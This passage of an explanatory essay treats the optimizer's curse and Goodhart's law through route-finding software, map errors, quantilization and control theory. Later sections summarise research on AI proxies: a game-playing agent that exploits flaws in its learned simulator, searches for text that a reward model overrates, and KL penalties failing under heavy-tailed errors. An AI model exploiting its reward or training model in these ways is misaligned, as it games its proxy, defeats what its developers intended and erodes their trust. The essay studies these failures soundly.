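Errors have less influence on the choice when the true times are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three equally spaced options, but a mistake in their program made the difference between prediction and outcome look too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. For routes that truly take 27, 30 and 33 minutes, with the same 3-minute errors, the chosen route takes on average 1.6 minutes longer than predicted (0.7 by the original figures), and the software finds the fastest route 73 percent of the time. If the routes are 6 minutes apart instead of 3, the average difference falls to 0.6 minutes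 and the software finds the fastest route 92 percent of the time.

### Shared road segments

Routes between two places overlap, often for most of their length. If ten routes begin on the same ring road and the software underestimates the travel time on that road by 4 minutes, all ten look 4 minutes too fast. The driver will be late that day, but the error didn't affect which route was chosen. Over many days such errors average out.

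Only errors that differ between routes produce the curse. Suppose three quarters of the error variance of 9 comes from segments that all ten routes share. The remaining variance is 2.25, so the errors that differ have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, and the best-looking route looks too fast by 2.3 minutes instead of 4.6.

Overlap also brings the routes' true times closer together, which makes a wrong choice more likely. But if it shrinks the true differences between routes and the errors they don't share in the same proportion, the bias shrinks in that proportion too. This is one reason why a route optimiser that compares thousands of paths, most of which differ by a few streets, has less bias than a choice among thousands of independent options.

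### When the noise is unequal

At the courier depot, the curse biased the forecast but not the ranking, because every estimate was equally noisy. The ranking is biased too when the software's estimates are more accurate for some roads than for others.

Suppose that routes between two districts take 32 minutes on average, with a variance of 9 between routes. The software estimates 27 minutes for route A and 29 for route B. Route A is a back road, and the variance of the error in its estimate is 27. Route B is a main road with an error variance of 3. The best estimate of each true time starts from the average of 32 and moves part of the way towards the software's figure. The part is 9/(9 + noise variance), the same fraction as in the regressional formula:

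- Route A: 32 − (9/36) × 5 = 30.75 minutes
- Route B: 32 − (9/12) × 3 = 29.75 minutes

So B is the better choice by one minute on average, although its raw estimate is two minutes slower. Given the example's figures and normal distributions, B will actually be faster about 63 percent of the time.

A route optimiser that ranks many routes by raw travel-time estimates tends to choose the roads it has the least data on, because their estimates vary the most and so are most often the lowest. Garrabrant's view that the regressional variant is benign holds less well here, because optimising harder for low estimates can select for noise rather than speed.

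The correction depends on the average it starts from. If routes between the two districts took less than 30 minutes on average, A would have the shorter corrected time, because its low estimate would be closer to the expected time for any route there. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the corrected estimates remove the average disappointment and lead to better choices, but only if the assumed distribution of true times is the real one. If the assumed distribution is too wide, the correction is too weak and some of the bias remains. Smith and Winkler suggest using the estimates to help set the average, which gives some protection against a poor initial guess.

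### Upper bounds in Beijing and Chengdu

A driver with a train to catch may care more about a route's travel time on a bad day than about its average. For this driver, software can calculate an upper bound for each route, a time the journey should rarely exceed, and choose the route with the lowest bound. In *Joint Upper-Bound Coverage and Route-Choice Utility*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether more reliable bounds lead to better choices.

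The study used recorded road speeds from Beijing and Chengdu. In each city, it fixed 150 pairs of origins and destinations, three candidate paths for each pair, and 14 test days. Repeated departures during each day gave 117,600 route choices in Beijing and 52,500 in Chengdu for each forecasting model. The study simulated travel times for every path by combining the forecast speeds with errors from past forecasts. The raw bound was the 90th percentile of these simulated times.

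Even if each bound holds 90 percent of the time, all three will hold at once less often. Long and colleagues therefore calibrated the bounds jointly. They added a multiple of each path's spread to its bound, and used separate calibration days to set the multiple so that all three bounds would hold at once about 90 percent of the time. A trip counted as late if it exceeded a fixed time budget.

| City and forecasting model | All three bounds held, raw → calibrated | Chosen path's bound held, raw → calibrated | Change in lateness | Change in average time |
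|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, M1 | 83.19% → 92.26% | 87.71% → 94.24% | +0.16 points | +0.6 seconds |
| Chengdu, M1 | 75.14% → 88.33% | 79.50% → 90.25% | +0.78 points | +3.1 seconds |
| Chengdu, M2 | 74.01% → 90.64% | 81.12% → 92.99% | +0.92 points | +4.4 seconds |

Calibration made the bounds more reliable but the routes slightly worse. It adds more minutes to a path with a wide spread, so a slightly faster but less predictable path can fall below a rival in the ranking. When Long and colleagues replaced each path's own spread with a constant as a check, neither the ranking nor lateness changed. Most of the changed choices were close calls. With model M2 in Chengdu, 60 percent of them fell in the quarter of cases where the two lowest raw bounds were closest. Among all the changes, 756 made a punctual trip late and 273 made a late trip punctual.

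Better forecasts reduced lateness. Model M2's average error in road speed was 14.91 percent lower than that of M0, the simplest model. When both models used raw bounds, lateness in Chengdu was 1.46 percentage points lower with M2, and the average trip was 7.5 seconds shorter. The models also differed in how their errors were distributed, so the gain may not come from the lower average error alone. Changing the rule for choosing routes also reduced lateness. With M2, 17.47 percent of trips were late when the rule was to choose the lowest raw bound, compared with 16.81 percent when it was to choose the lowest average simulated time. Perfect foresight would have reduced this to 12.83 percent.

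The second column of percentages shows that the chosen path's raw bound in Chengdu held only about 80 percent of the time instead of 90. The optimizer's curse could explain the shortfall, but so could simulated ranges that were too narrow for every path. Long and colleagues do not attribute it to selection.

The study replayed recorded speeds that the data providers had already smoothed and filled in. The replay did not include drivers responding to the advice, changing route on the way or adding to the traffic on a recommended road. The test was also short, at two weeks in each city, and the differences in lateness were small, at most 92 extra late trips in 10,000. The evidence is good enough to show that a bound's reliability and its usefulness for choosing a route are different properties.

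### Correcting the estimates

The correction for routes A and B is called shrinkage, because it shrinks extreme estimates towards an average. Yan, Johndrow and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency of ETA Prediction*, derive it for single road segments. If N recorded trips cover a segment, the weight on their average is

Nτ² / (Nτ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of a single trip and τ² is the variance of true times between segments. The rest of the weight goes to the average over all segments. The example above fits this formula if a single trip has a variance of 27 and the software has seen one trip on route A and nine on route B.

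A route's time is the sum of its segment times, so a standard method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can run unchanged on the corrected segment times. The correction formula assumes normal distributions and independent segments. When delays on different segments are correlated, the best estimate for a route also uses data from trips that shared no segment with it, which takes too much computation on a map with millions of segments. In numerical experiments by Yan and colleagues, the error of the simple segment method was often very close to the optimum.

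Averaging speeds from earlier weeks can improve route choice. In *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing*, Singer, Bistritz and colleagues (2026) replayed 4.6 million Seoul trips of at least 30 minutes over 13 months. Trips routed by the speeds recorded at the same time one week earlier took on average 2.32 minutes longer than trips routed on live data. An average over earlier weeks, reduced to 25 citywide patterns to filter out noise, cut this delay to 1.23 minutes. Using speeds that were ten minutes old was hardly better, adding 1.15 minutes. With the filtered forecast, one trip in a hundred still took almost 12 minutes longer or more.

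Another remedy is to split the recorded trips in half. The software could choose a route using one half and then predict its travel time from the other. In the example with ten equal routes, estimates from each half have errors with a standard deviation of 4.2 minutes. The winner looks 6.5 minutes too fast in the half used to select it, but its estimate from the other half averages 30 minutes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this second estimate is unbiased whatever the distribution of true times, provided the two sets of errors are independent. They would not be independent if both halves came from the same snowy afternoon. This method also leaves the software less data for choosing a route, so it will pick the wrong one more often.

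### Training for good decisions

Neither remedy accounts for which errors change the choice of route. If two routes actually take 30 and 31 minutes, a model that predicts 25 and 26 is wrong by 5 minutes on each but still picks the faster one, while a model that predicts 30.8 and 30.5 is within a minute on both but picks the slower one. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes decision-focused learning as a response to this mismatch. This method trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions, usually measured by regret, which here is the extra time the chosen route actually takes compared with the fastest one.

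Aldridge-Krawciw and Aldridge (2026), in *Low-Rank Denoising for Predict-then-Optimize*, compared several methods on an artificial grid with 40 road segments, varying how strongly the segment costs depart from a linear pattern. The raw method ran the route search on one noisy measurement of each segment. SPO+, a decision-focused method (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022), predicted the costs from background features with a linear model. The Ledoit-Wolf filter is a form of shrinkage that accounts for how costs vary together. The table gives the average regret in percent.

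| Method | Linear costs | Mildly nonlinear | Strongly nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 6.71 | 5.87 | 4.57 |
| SPO+ | 0.82 | 1.38 | 8.04 |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 1.75 | 1.77 | 2.91 |

SPO+ did best of the three where its linear model was roughly right, but worse than no correction where the model was badly wrong. Shrinkage beat the raw measurements everywhere. Aldridge-Krawciw and Aldridge also found a case where a filter lowered the squared error of the costs but raised regret from 4.58 to 5.23 percent, apparently because it distorted the differences in cost between paths. These results all come from simulated costs on a very small network.

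Decision-focused training is also slow because methods like SPO+ must repeatedly solve a routing problem for every training example. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) reports a method that avoids this and trained 4 to 100 times faster on the same kind of grid, with competitive results. A predictor trained only on route choices may not predict travel times accurately, so a service that shows arrival times would still need a separate estimate for the chosen route.

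Uber decided against including route finding in the training of its traffic forecasts. Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal (2026) explain in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* that rebuilding a mature routing system would have made the project much larger and riskier. Their model predicts the time for each road segment, and the routing software adds up these times. They warn that the squared error for segments can fall while the error for whole trips rises.

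A model can have a lower mean squared error on each segment and still predict whole trips less accurately. If a trip has 50 segments, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the mean squared error per segment is 16 and the typical error for the trip is 28 seconds. A new model might cut the standard deviation to 3 seconds but predict every segment 1 second too short. Its mean squared error per segment is only 10, but the shortfalls add up, and the typical error for the trip is 54 seconds. Uber had a similar problem when its forecasts drifted in the days after each weekly retraining, and solved it by continually correcting them against the latest observed times. In a worldwide trial, the new system improved the accuracy of predicted arrival times on long trips by 6 percent.

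### Predicted and actual times on real roads

Field data are consistent with the optimizer's curse, but they don't show how much of the delay it causes. *Reported and calculated commute travel times* compares the answers of 7,022 people in a Canadian travel survey with times from Google Maps. Drivers reported trips that were five minutes longer on average than Google Maps calculated, while walking and cycling times matched. The optimizer's curse could produce this pattern if driving times are harder to estimate. But the gap could also come from time spent parking, people rounding their answers up, or drivers taking a different route from the one on the map.

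Drivers who leave the recommended route also complicate the comparison. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) studied 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai, where actual travel times were longer than the predicted optimum. It attributes the gap to couriers, who often preferred to go to the nearest next stop rather than follow the quickest order. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) modelled a similar problem in a simulated ride service. The company's estimated arrival times were wrong because drivers had their own route preferences, and predicting the range of those preferences made the errors much smaller.

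The largest data set comes from Uber. Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues (2022), in *DeeprETA*, treat the predicted time for the best route as a noisy estimate and train a second model to predict the difference between that estimate and the actual time. After training on about 1.4 billion requests, the correction reduced the average absolute error by 7.83 percent. Such a model can learn to offset the optimizer's curse even if nobody has identified it, because it learns from the outcomes of trips for which the software had already picked a best route. It also learns to correct for time lost to finding parking, wrong turns and detours, so the 7.83 percent does not show how large the curse is. Because the correction comes after the route search, it can improve the forecast but cannot fix a bad choice between A and B.

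Companies may also hide the effect by adding a safety margin to the predicted time. AppleInsider's *Informal testing finds Apple Maps arrival times are intentionally conservative* reported on one driver who compared navigation apps on his commute. With enough padding, a driver can arrive by the predicted time even though the software's original estimate was too low.

A company that logs every trip could isolate the curse by comparing trips on the same route on different days. On some days the route has the lowest estimated time, so the software recommends it. On other days another route has a lower estimate, but some drivers take this one anyway. If trips take longer than predicted only on the days when the software recommends the route, parking and wrong turns can't be the explanation, because they happen on both kinds of days.

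## What happens when optimisation leaves the range where the proxy was accurate?

Comparing more routes does little extra damage as long as the errors in their estimated travel times are normally distributed. But errors caused by mistakes in the map are not normally distributed. A collapsed bridge that is still on the map, or a dirt track stored with the speed of a paved road, can make a route look half an hour faster than it is.

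Suppose map errors make one candidate path in 1,000 look faster than every sound path. The software then picks a faulty path whenever the candidates include one. For n independent candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With the same map, this chance rises from 1 percent for 10 candidates to 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000.

Real route searches are closer to the upper end of that scale. Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the lowest total of any path on the map, so it will use a false shortcut for every trip that the shortcut appears to shorten. Errors that make a road look worse than it is do less harm. If the map wrongly shows a good road as closed, drivers take the second-best route and lose a few minutes.

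Outside the range where the proxy was accurate, the most attractive estimates are the least reliable. Suppose routes between two districts take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the software estimates them correctly unless there is a map error. One route in 1,000 has such an error, which gives it an estimate anywhere between 10 and 20 minutes. By Bayes' rule, a route with an estimate of 20 minutes has a 16 percent chance of being faulty. The chance rises to 69 percent at 18 minutes and 98 percent at 16 minutes. With map errors like these, the courier depot can no longer safely pick the round with the best estimate.

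### Documented wrong turns

Drivers can also run into a map error by chance, without the route search favouring it. To tell whether the search is responsible, an analyst can compare how often a fault appears on the chosen routes with how often it would appear on a reasonable route picked at random. Similar rates mean the search added little or no risk, while a much higher rate on the chosen routes means it caused most of the risk. With 1,000 candidates in the example above, the rates are 63 percent for chosen routes and 0.1 percent for random ones.

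Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 in Hickory, North Carolina, when his car went off a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His family sued Google for negligence, alleging that he was following Google Maps and that the company had known of the collapse but had not updated its map (Schoenbaum, 2023). The court filing includes emails from a resident who reported the bridge through the app in September 2020, and a confirmation that Google was reviewing her suggestion. A Google spokesman told the Associated Press that the company aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

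If the family's account is right, bad data was to blame. Paxson was about four miles from home, with few sensible routes to choose from, and a driver with an outdated paper map could easily have gone the same way. The family also argues in its suit that Google could have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge for years.

The search probably played a larger part in the Los Angeles fires of December 2017. The Skirball Fire had closed the 405 freeway, and police warned drivers not to rely on navigation apps to get around the closure. Officials told LAist (2017) that the apps had sent some drivers into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. A motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2017) noted that such apps often use traffic data to build elaborate detours over side streets and mountain roads. According to the OC Register's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic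 matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires*, the motion said that the apps directed drivers to the evacuated areas because the data showed no traffic there.

The traffic data may well have been correct. An empty street is a fast street on an ordinary day, but during an evacuation it may be empty because the police have closed it. The relationship between traffic and a good route has then changed, as in the extremal variant's change of regime. The fire caused that change, but searching for the emptiest streets makes a driver much more likely to end up on a closed one. A route picked at random from all the ways around the freeway would have entered the fire zone less often.

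On 19 November 2023, drivers returning from Las Vegas to Los Angeles found Interstate 15 closed. Google Maps offered a detour that was supposed to save 50 minutes, according to KION's *Google Maps mistake leaves dozens of families stranded in the desert*, but it ended on a dirt road in the Mojave Desert, where dozens of cars got stuck. Fox 11's *Google Maps detour between LA and Las Vegas sends family into Mojave* reported that Google apologised. Two causes seem to have contributed. The map must have wrongly treated the track as passable before anyone searched, but on most days this error was harmless because the map still showed the interstate as faster. The closure pushed the search out to roads that hardly anyone uses for this trip and for which there was probably little speed data.

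The data behind the apps' advice are not public, so these attributions rest on press reports and on allegations by people with a stake in the matter.

### When harder optimisation stops helping

The harm from stronger optimisation depends largely on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the familiar model in which the metric M is the goal G plus an error. They work out what happens to G as selection is restricted to options with higher and higher M. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of G and the error, meaning how quickly the probability falls as values become more extreme. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/x raised to some power, has a heavy one.

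In these cases, the error is independent of the goal:

| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between M and G falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | G improves, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | G improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | M becomes an excellent guide to G |
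| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | M and G become negatively correlated |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless, and a strong one when it is harmful.

The two middle rows of the table differ in how far an option overshoots the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and one with G = 1 needs at least 9. With an exponential error, both overshoot the threshold by the same amount on average, so M no longer gives any information about G. With a power law, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error the option needed. If the density falls like x^(−3.5), options that pass have an average M of 16.7 when G = 0 and 16 when G = 1, so the worse option scores higher on average.

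*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, describes how a very high M is most likely to arise. With normal distributions, the goal value and the error are probably both fairly large, because pushing either one further quickly becomes very improbable. With heavy tails, a single huge value is the most likely cause, and it will almost always be the error if the error has the heavier tail.

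El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a designer can safely be. When the error follows a power law and the metric has correlation ρ with the goal, the designer should select at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. That is the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent for 0.99. When the error is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, the limit is about one option in 50 billion. The correlation in ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how hard a metric can safely be optimised.

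El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift a user's taste. The metric was a test that assumed taste shifts much less easily than it does. Across all settings of the algorithm, the metric's correlation with the goal was 0.8. After 100,000 random draws, the setting with the highest metric scored 61,099 on the metric but only 986 on the goal, while the best setting available scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this suggestive, not compelling, but it does show that choosing the setting with the highest metric can give a very poor result even when the metric correlates strongly with the goal.

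The damage is limited when the proxy's error is independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal falls back to the average it would have without any optimisation. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, though one reader of the earlier essay objected that ending up where one started isn't very bad. Map errors can be worse because they depend on the goal. For example, a route's estimate can be hugely optimistic because the route is missing a bridge.

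When the proxy's error depends on the goal, optimising the proxy can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

A lighter tail isn't always safer either. In the dependent case Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed, the expected goal falls like 1/m^(b−1) as the threshold m rises, where a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 if b = 3 and by 16 if b = 5.

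A comment under the Thomas and Kwa essay gives a simpler example. The goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the same error applied everywhere, the expected goal would rise without limit as selection got stricter. Removing the error from the best options prevents this, because mismeasured ordinary options then outnumber correctly measured excellent ones among those selected. The expected goal tends to 1, not 0 as the comment suggests, because ordinary options near 1 need the smallest error to score highly, but this doesn't change the comment's conclusion.

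*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) uses these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal of such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. This last step is a judgement about real systems and does not follow from the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions.

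The argument is weaker for route software, where the goal can be measured after each trip. A navigation company can compare actual travel times for routes from narrow and wide searches, and stop widening the search when the times get worse. Rare faults take longer to detect this way, though. If one trip in 10,000 ends at a missing bridge, average travel times will hardly change.

### Is heavy-tailed noise regressional or extremal?

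Thomas and Kwa treat their heavy-tailed case as regressional, and the essay's technical sequel is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The error in their model is independent of the goal, so the relationship between proxy and goal is the same at the extremes as elsewhere, which makes the case regressional by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

Garrabrant's own test suggests the opposite, because the collapse under heavy tails, like the extremal effect, disappears when everything is normally distributed.

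In practice, whether the same noise is regressional or extremal depends on how much of its tail the designer has seen. On the map with one faulty path in 1,000, a designer who checks 100 paths has a 90 percent chance of finding no fault, and may well conclude that the errors are small and normally distributed. A wide search then reaches errors that this model does not allow for, which is model insufficiency, one of the two forms of the extremal variant. A designer who checks 100,000 paths will find about 100 faults and can discount very low estimates accordingly, so for this designer the noise is regressional.

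If the regressional label is correct, heavy tails show that regressional Goodhart isn't always benign. Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, but this assumes that a higher proxy value still means a higher expected value for the goal.

A critical review of the essay found independence implausible for most applications. The reviewer argued that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in a different domain. For example, smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Thomas and Kwa agreed that the extremal variant matters more overall, but they had wanted to show that optimisation can fail even without it.

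### Instruments outside their range

A controller can push a system beyond the range its instruments can measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Above that limit, a given reading corresponds to more damage than the same reading does below it.

Suppose a boiler's pressure gauge reads correctly up to 10 bar but shows only a fifth of any rise above that. A controller set to 9 bar works well. If someone raises the setting to 10.5 bar, the controller keeps heating until the gauge reads 10.5, when the real pressure is 12.5 bar. If the gauge could not read above 10 bar, the controller would keep heating until something else stopped it.

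Here the controller caused the fault by driving the pressure into the range where the gauge is wrong. If the set value had stayed at 9 bar and an outside fire had heated the boiler, the gauge would have been wrong in the same way, but the controller would not have caused the fault. It would still have cut the heat, because even the wrong reading is above 9 bar.

A false altimeter reading led to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, which killed nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) reconstructed the accident in *Crashed during approach*. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet when the aircraft was at almost 2,000 feet.

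The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter and accepted the reading as valid. It switched to the mode for the last moments of a landing, which normally begins at 27 feet, and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the normal descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell. The crew had joined that path from above, where low thrust is normal, so the idle engines did not stand out. They noticed the loss of speed only when the stall warning went off, and did not recover in time. The Board also found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet stable.

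The accident resulted from a sensor fault, not a Goodhart effect. The altimeter gave its false reading before the autothrottle acted on it, and nothing the autothrottle did made such a reading more likely. The autothrottle did not compare options or push any value to an extreme. But because it acted on the false reading, the results were far worse than if the reading had only appeared on a display. The accident does resemble the extremal variant in one respect. A reading below 27 feet had reliably meant that the aircraft was about to touch down, and the rule for cutting thrust did not allow for exceptions. Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed a difference of nearly 2,000 feet.

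### Doyle's counterexample

Optimisation can also make a controller fragile at the design stage. The room in the earlier example had a gain of 0.39 and would become unstable at 2, so its heating and cooling could be about five times as strong as the engineer believed before the temperature ran out of control. Engineers call this tolerance a stability margin.

If an optimal controller can read every variable perfectly, the system is guaranteed to stay stable when the actuator is as weak as half the strength the model assumes, or any amount stronger. LQG controllers have only noisy readings, so they use a Kalman filter to estimate the variables and calculate the best response to that estimate. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a 1978 paper by John Doyle with the three-word abstract "There are none," showed that these controllers lose the guarantee.

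His counterexample has two variables, both of which grow on their own unless something holds them back. The controller can push only one of them, and the sensor reads only the other. Two numbers describe the optimal design:

- f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the penalty on errors relative to the cost of acting
- d = 2 + √(4 + s), where s is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise

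The system becomes unstable if the real actuator is stronger than the modelled one by more than a fraction 1/(f·d). For q = s = 60, both f and d are 10, so an actuator just over 1 percent too strong will destabilise the system. A designer who raises q and s to get smaller errors needs a more accurate model, because the margin shrinks to 0.01 percent when both are about 10,000.

This fits the model-insufficiency form of the extremal variant. A 1 percent error in modelling the actuator barely affects a mild controller, but optimising performance on the model can lead to designs that fail because of the same error. Some optimal controllers are robust, like the one in the room example, but Doyle's result means that optimality is no evidence of robustness, so engineers have to check the margin of each design separately. The field of robust control grew up in response to this problem.

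### Planning inside a learned model

Some controllers learn a model of their surroundings from data and then search that model for a good sequence of actions. The search tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates, much as a route search uses a false shortcut.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured the effect in *World Models*. They trained a neural network to imitate part of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs, and then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. When the imitation had almost no randomness, the player survived an average of 2,086 time steps in it but only 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random would have survived 210. The trained player had learned to move in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from firing. With more randomness in the imitation, the player could no longer rely on this flaw, and its average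 fell to 918 steps there but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

Optimisation caused this failure. The imitation was good enough to train a capable player, and a player moving at random would rarely have found the sequences that disabled the monsters.

Newer work tries to make the model more accurate where the search is likely to go. Developers train these models to predict the next state but then use them to choose sequences of actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds synthetic training data to reduce this mismatch. In tests on navigation and object manipulation, planning with the improved models matched or beat a standard method based on random sampling, in a tenth of the time. This suggests that the weakness lies partly in the training data and is not inherent in planning with a learned model.

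Optimisation sometimes finds little to exploit in a proxy. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, networks that grade a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal. They also searched for 1,000 rounds for text that the larger grader would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have changed the language model's behaviour drastically, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues conclude that these graders probably have light-tailed errors, but caution that the errors are unlikely to be independent of quality and that future graders may differ.

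### Quantilization

If the highest-ranked options are the dangerous ones, one remedy is to stop always choosing the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, an ordinary way of picking an option, such as drawing a candidate path at random. It ranks the options by the proxy and draws one at random from the best fraction q.

For q = 1 percent, a path in the top group becomes 100 times as likely to be chosen as under the base distribution, and every other path is excluded. If one candidate in 1,000 has a map error, the chance of choosing a faulty path is therefore at most 100 × 0.1 percent, or 10 percent. This limit holds however fast the faulty paths look and however many candidates the software compares, and the designer doesn't need to know which paths are faulty.

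The drawback is a slower route when the map is right. Suppose the software compares 1,000 paths and correctly estimates how much time each sound path saves compared with the average path. These savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and a faulty path adds an hour.

| How the software chooses | Chance of a faulty path | Average saving on a sound path | Average saving overall |
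|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest estimate | 63% | 9.7 minutes | −34 minutes |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 8.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 5.3 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| At random from all paths | 0.1% | 0 minutes | −0.1 minutes |

Drawing from the top 1 percent of paths adds 1.7 minutes to every trip with a sound path but avoids most of the faults. The remaining 10 percent risk of a fault is still high. Drawing from the top 10 percent does better in this example, though the right fraction depends on how much harm a fault does. If faulty paths led off broken bridges, even a 1 percent risk would be unacceptable. Over ten trips on different routes, a 10 percent risk per trip gives a driver a 65 percent chance of at least one faulty path.

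A softer way to limit optimisation, common in training language models, is to penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability of each outcome under the original and new behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails if the proxy has a heavy tail. A system can raise its average score by 10 if it produces an outcome with a score of one million once in 100,000 times. With a heavy tail, the penalty for this gain shrinks towards zero as the outcomes become more extreme, even if those outcomes are worthless. A quantilizer avoids this problem once such outcomes are rare enough in the base distribution, because it can multiply their probability only by a fixed factor.

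*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports limiting optimisation. It models optimisation pressure as a limit on how far a system may depart from choosing at random. Unless the designer supplies an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a capable enough system that maximises the proxy without limit causes catastrophe. But however little information the designer supplies, some proxy improves on the present situation if the pressure is low enough. The result shows only that such a proxy exists, so a designer still has to find one and the right level of pressure.

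Quantilization also depends on a base distribution that is already fairly safe. In the Los Angeles fires, many of the detours around the closed freeway may have led through evacuated streets. If 5 percent of the candidate routes did, and their empty streets put them at the top of the ranking, the entire top 1 percent would run through the fire zone. A route drawn at random from that group would be no safer than the fastest one.

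## Why does feedback control erase the correlations it relies on?

Although burning fuel keeps a house warm, a good thermostat removes almost all the correlation between fuel use and indoor temperature over a winter. It does this without pushing the house to unusual temperatures. The furnace burns a lot of fuel on cold days and little on mild ones, so the house stays at about 20 degrees. Fuel use instead has a strong negative correlation with the outdoor temperature, which the furnace cannot affect.

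The economist Nick Rowe named this argument "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In his version, one econometrician concludes from the data that burning oil makes the weather colder and has no effect on the indoor temperature. Another thinks that warm weather reduces oil use and also has no effect on the indoor temperature. They agree that oil is irrelevant to the temperature indoors, so they switch off the furnace to save money.

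Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to the temperature in a room with a reasonably good one. His figures illustrate how control erases correlations, though he did not make that argument there. Velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, rose until 1997 and then fell. The Federal Reserve offset this by letting the money supply grow by 3.2 percent a year during the rise and 7.5 percent a year during the fall. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout, so someone who compared only money growth and inflation might conclude that they were unrelated.

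Goodhart's original sentence describes the thermostat better than the popular version does. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat makes temperature a target, but temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Goodhart, however, wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure "for control purposes". If someone ran the furnace at random, the house would be warmer after burning more fuel. This regularity disappears once a thermostat controls the furnace.

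### Kennaway's simulations

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated several simple controllers and measured these correlations. The first simulation has a controlled variable P, a set value R, a controller output O and a disturbance D:

- dO/dt = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

This is an integrating controller, which keeps raising its output for as long as P is below R. It senses P but not D. Kennaway set the gain k to 100 and R to 0, and let D vary randomly over about a second. The controller needs only about a hundredth of a second to respond. A run of a million steps, each lasting a millisecond, gave these results:

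| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output O and controlled variable P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and controlled variable P | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output O and disturbance D | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these runs. The only strong correlation is therefore between the disturbance and the output, which have no direct link. The disturbance affects the output only through P, which correlates with neither.

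The zero correlation between O and P follows from the first equation, which makes P proportional to the rate at which O changes when R is 0. Over a run, the average product of O and its rate of change is half the net change in O², divided by the length of the run. If O stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, even if control is poor. Kennaway found the same zero correlation when the disturbance changed ten times faster than the controller could respond.

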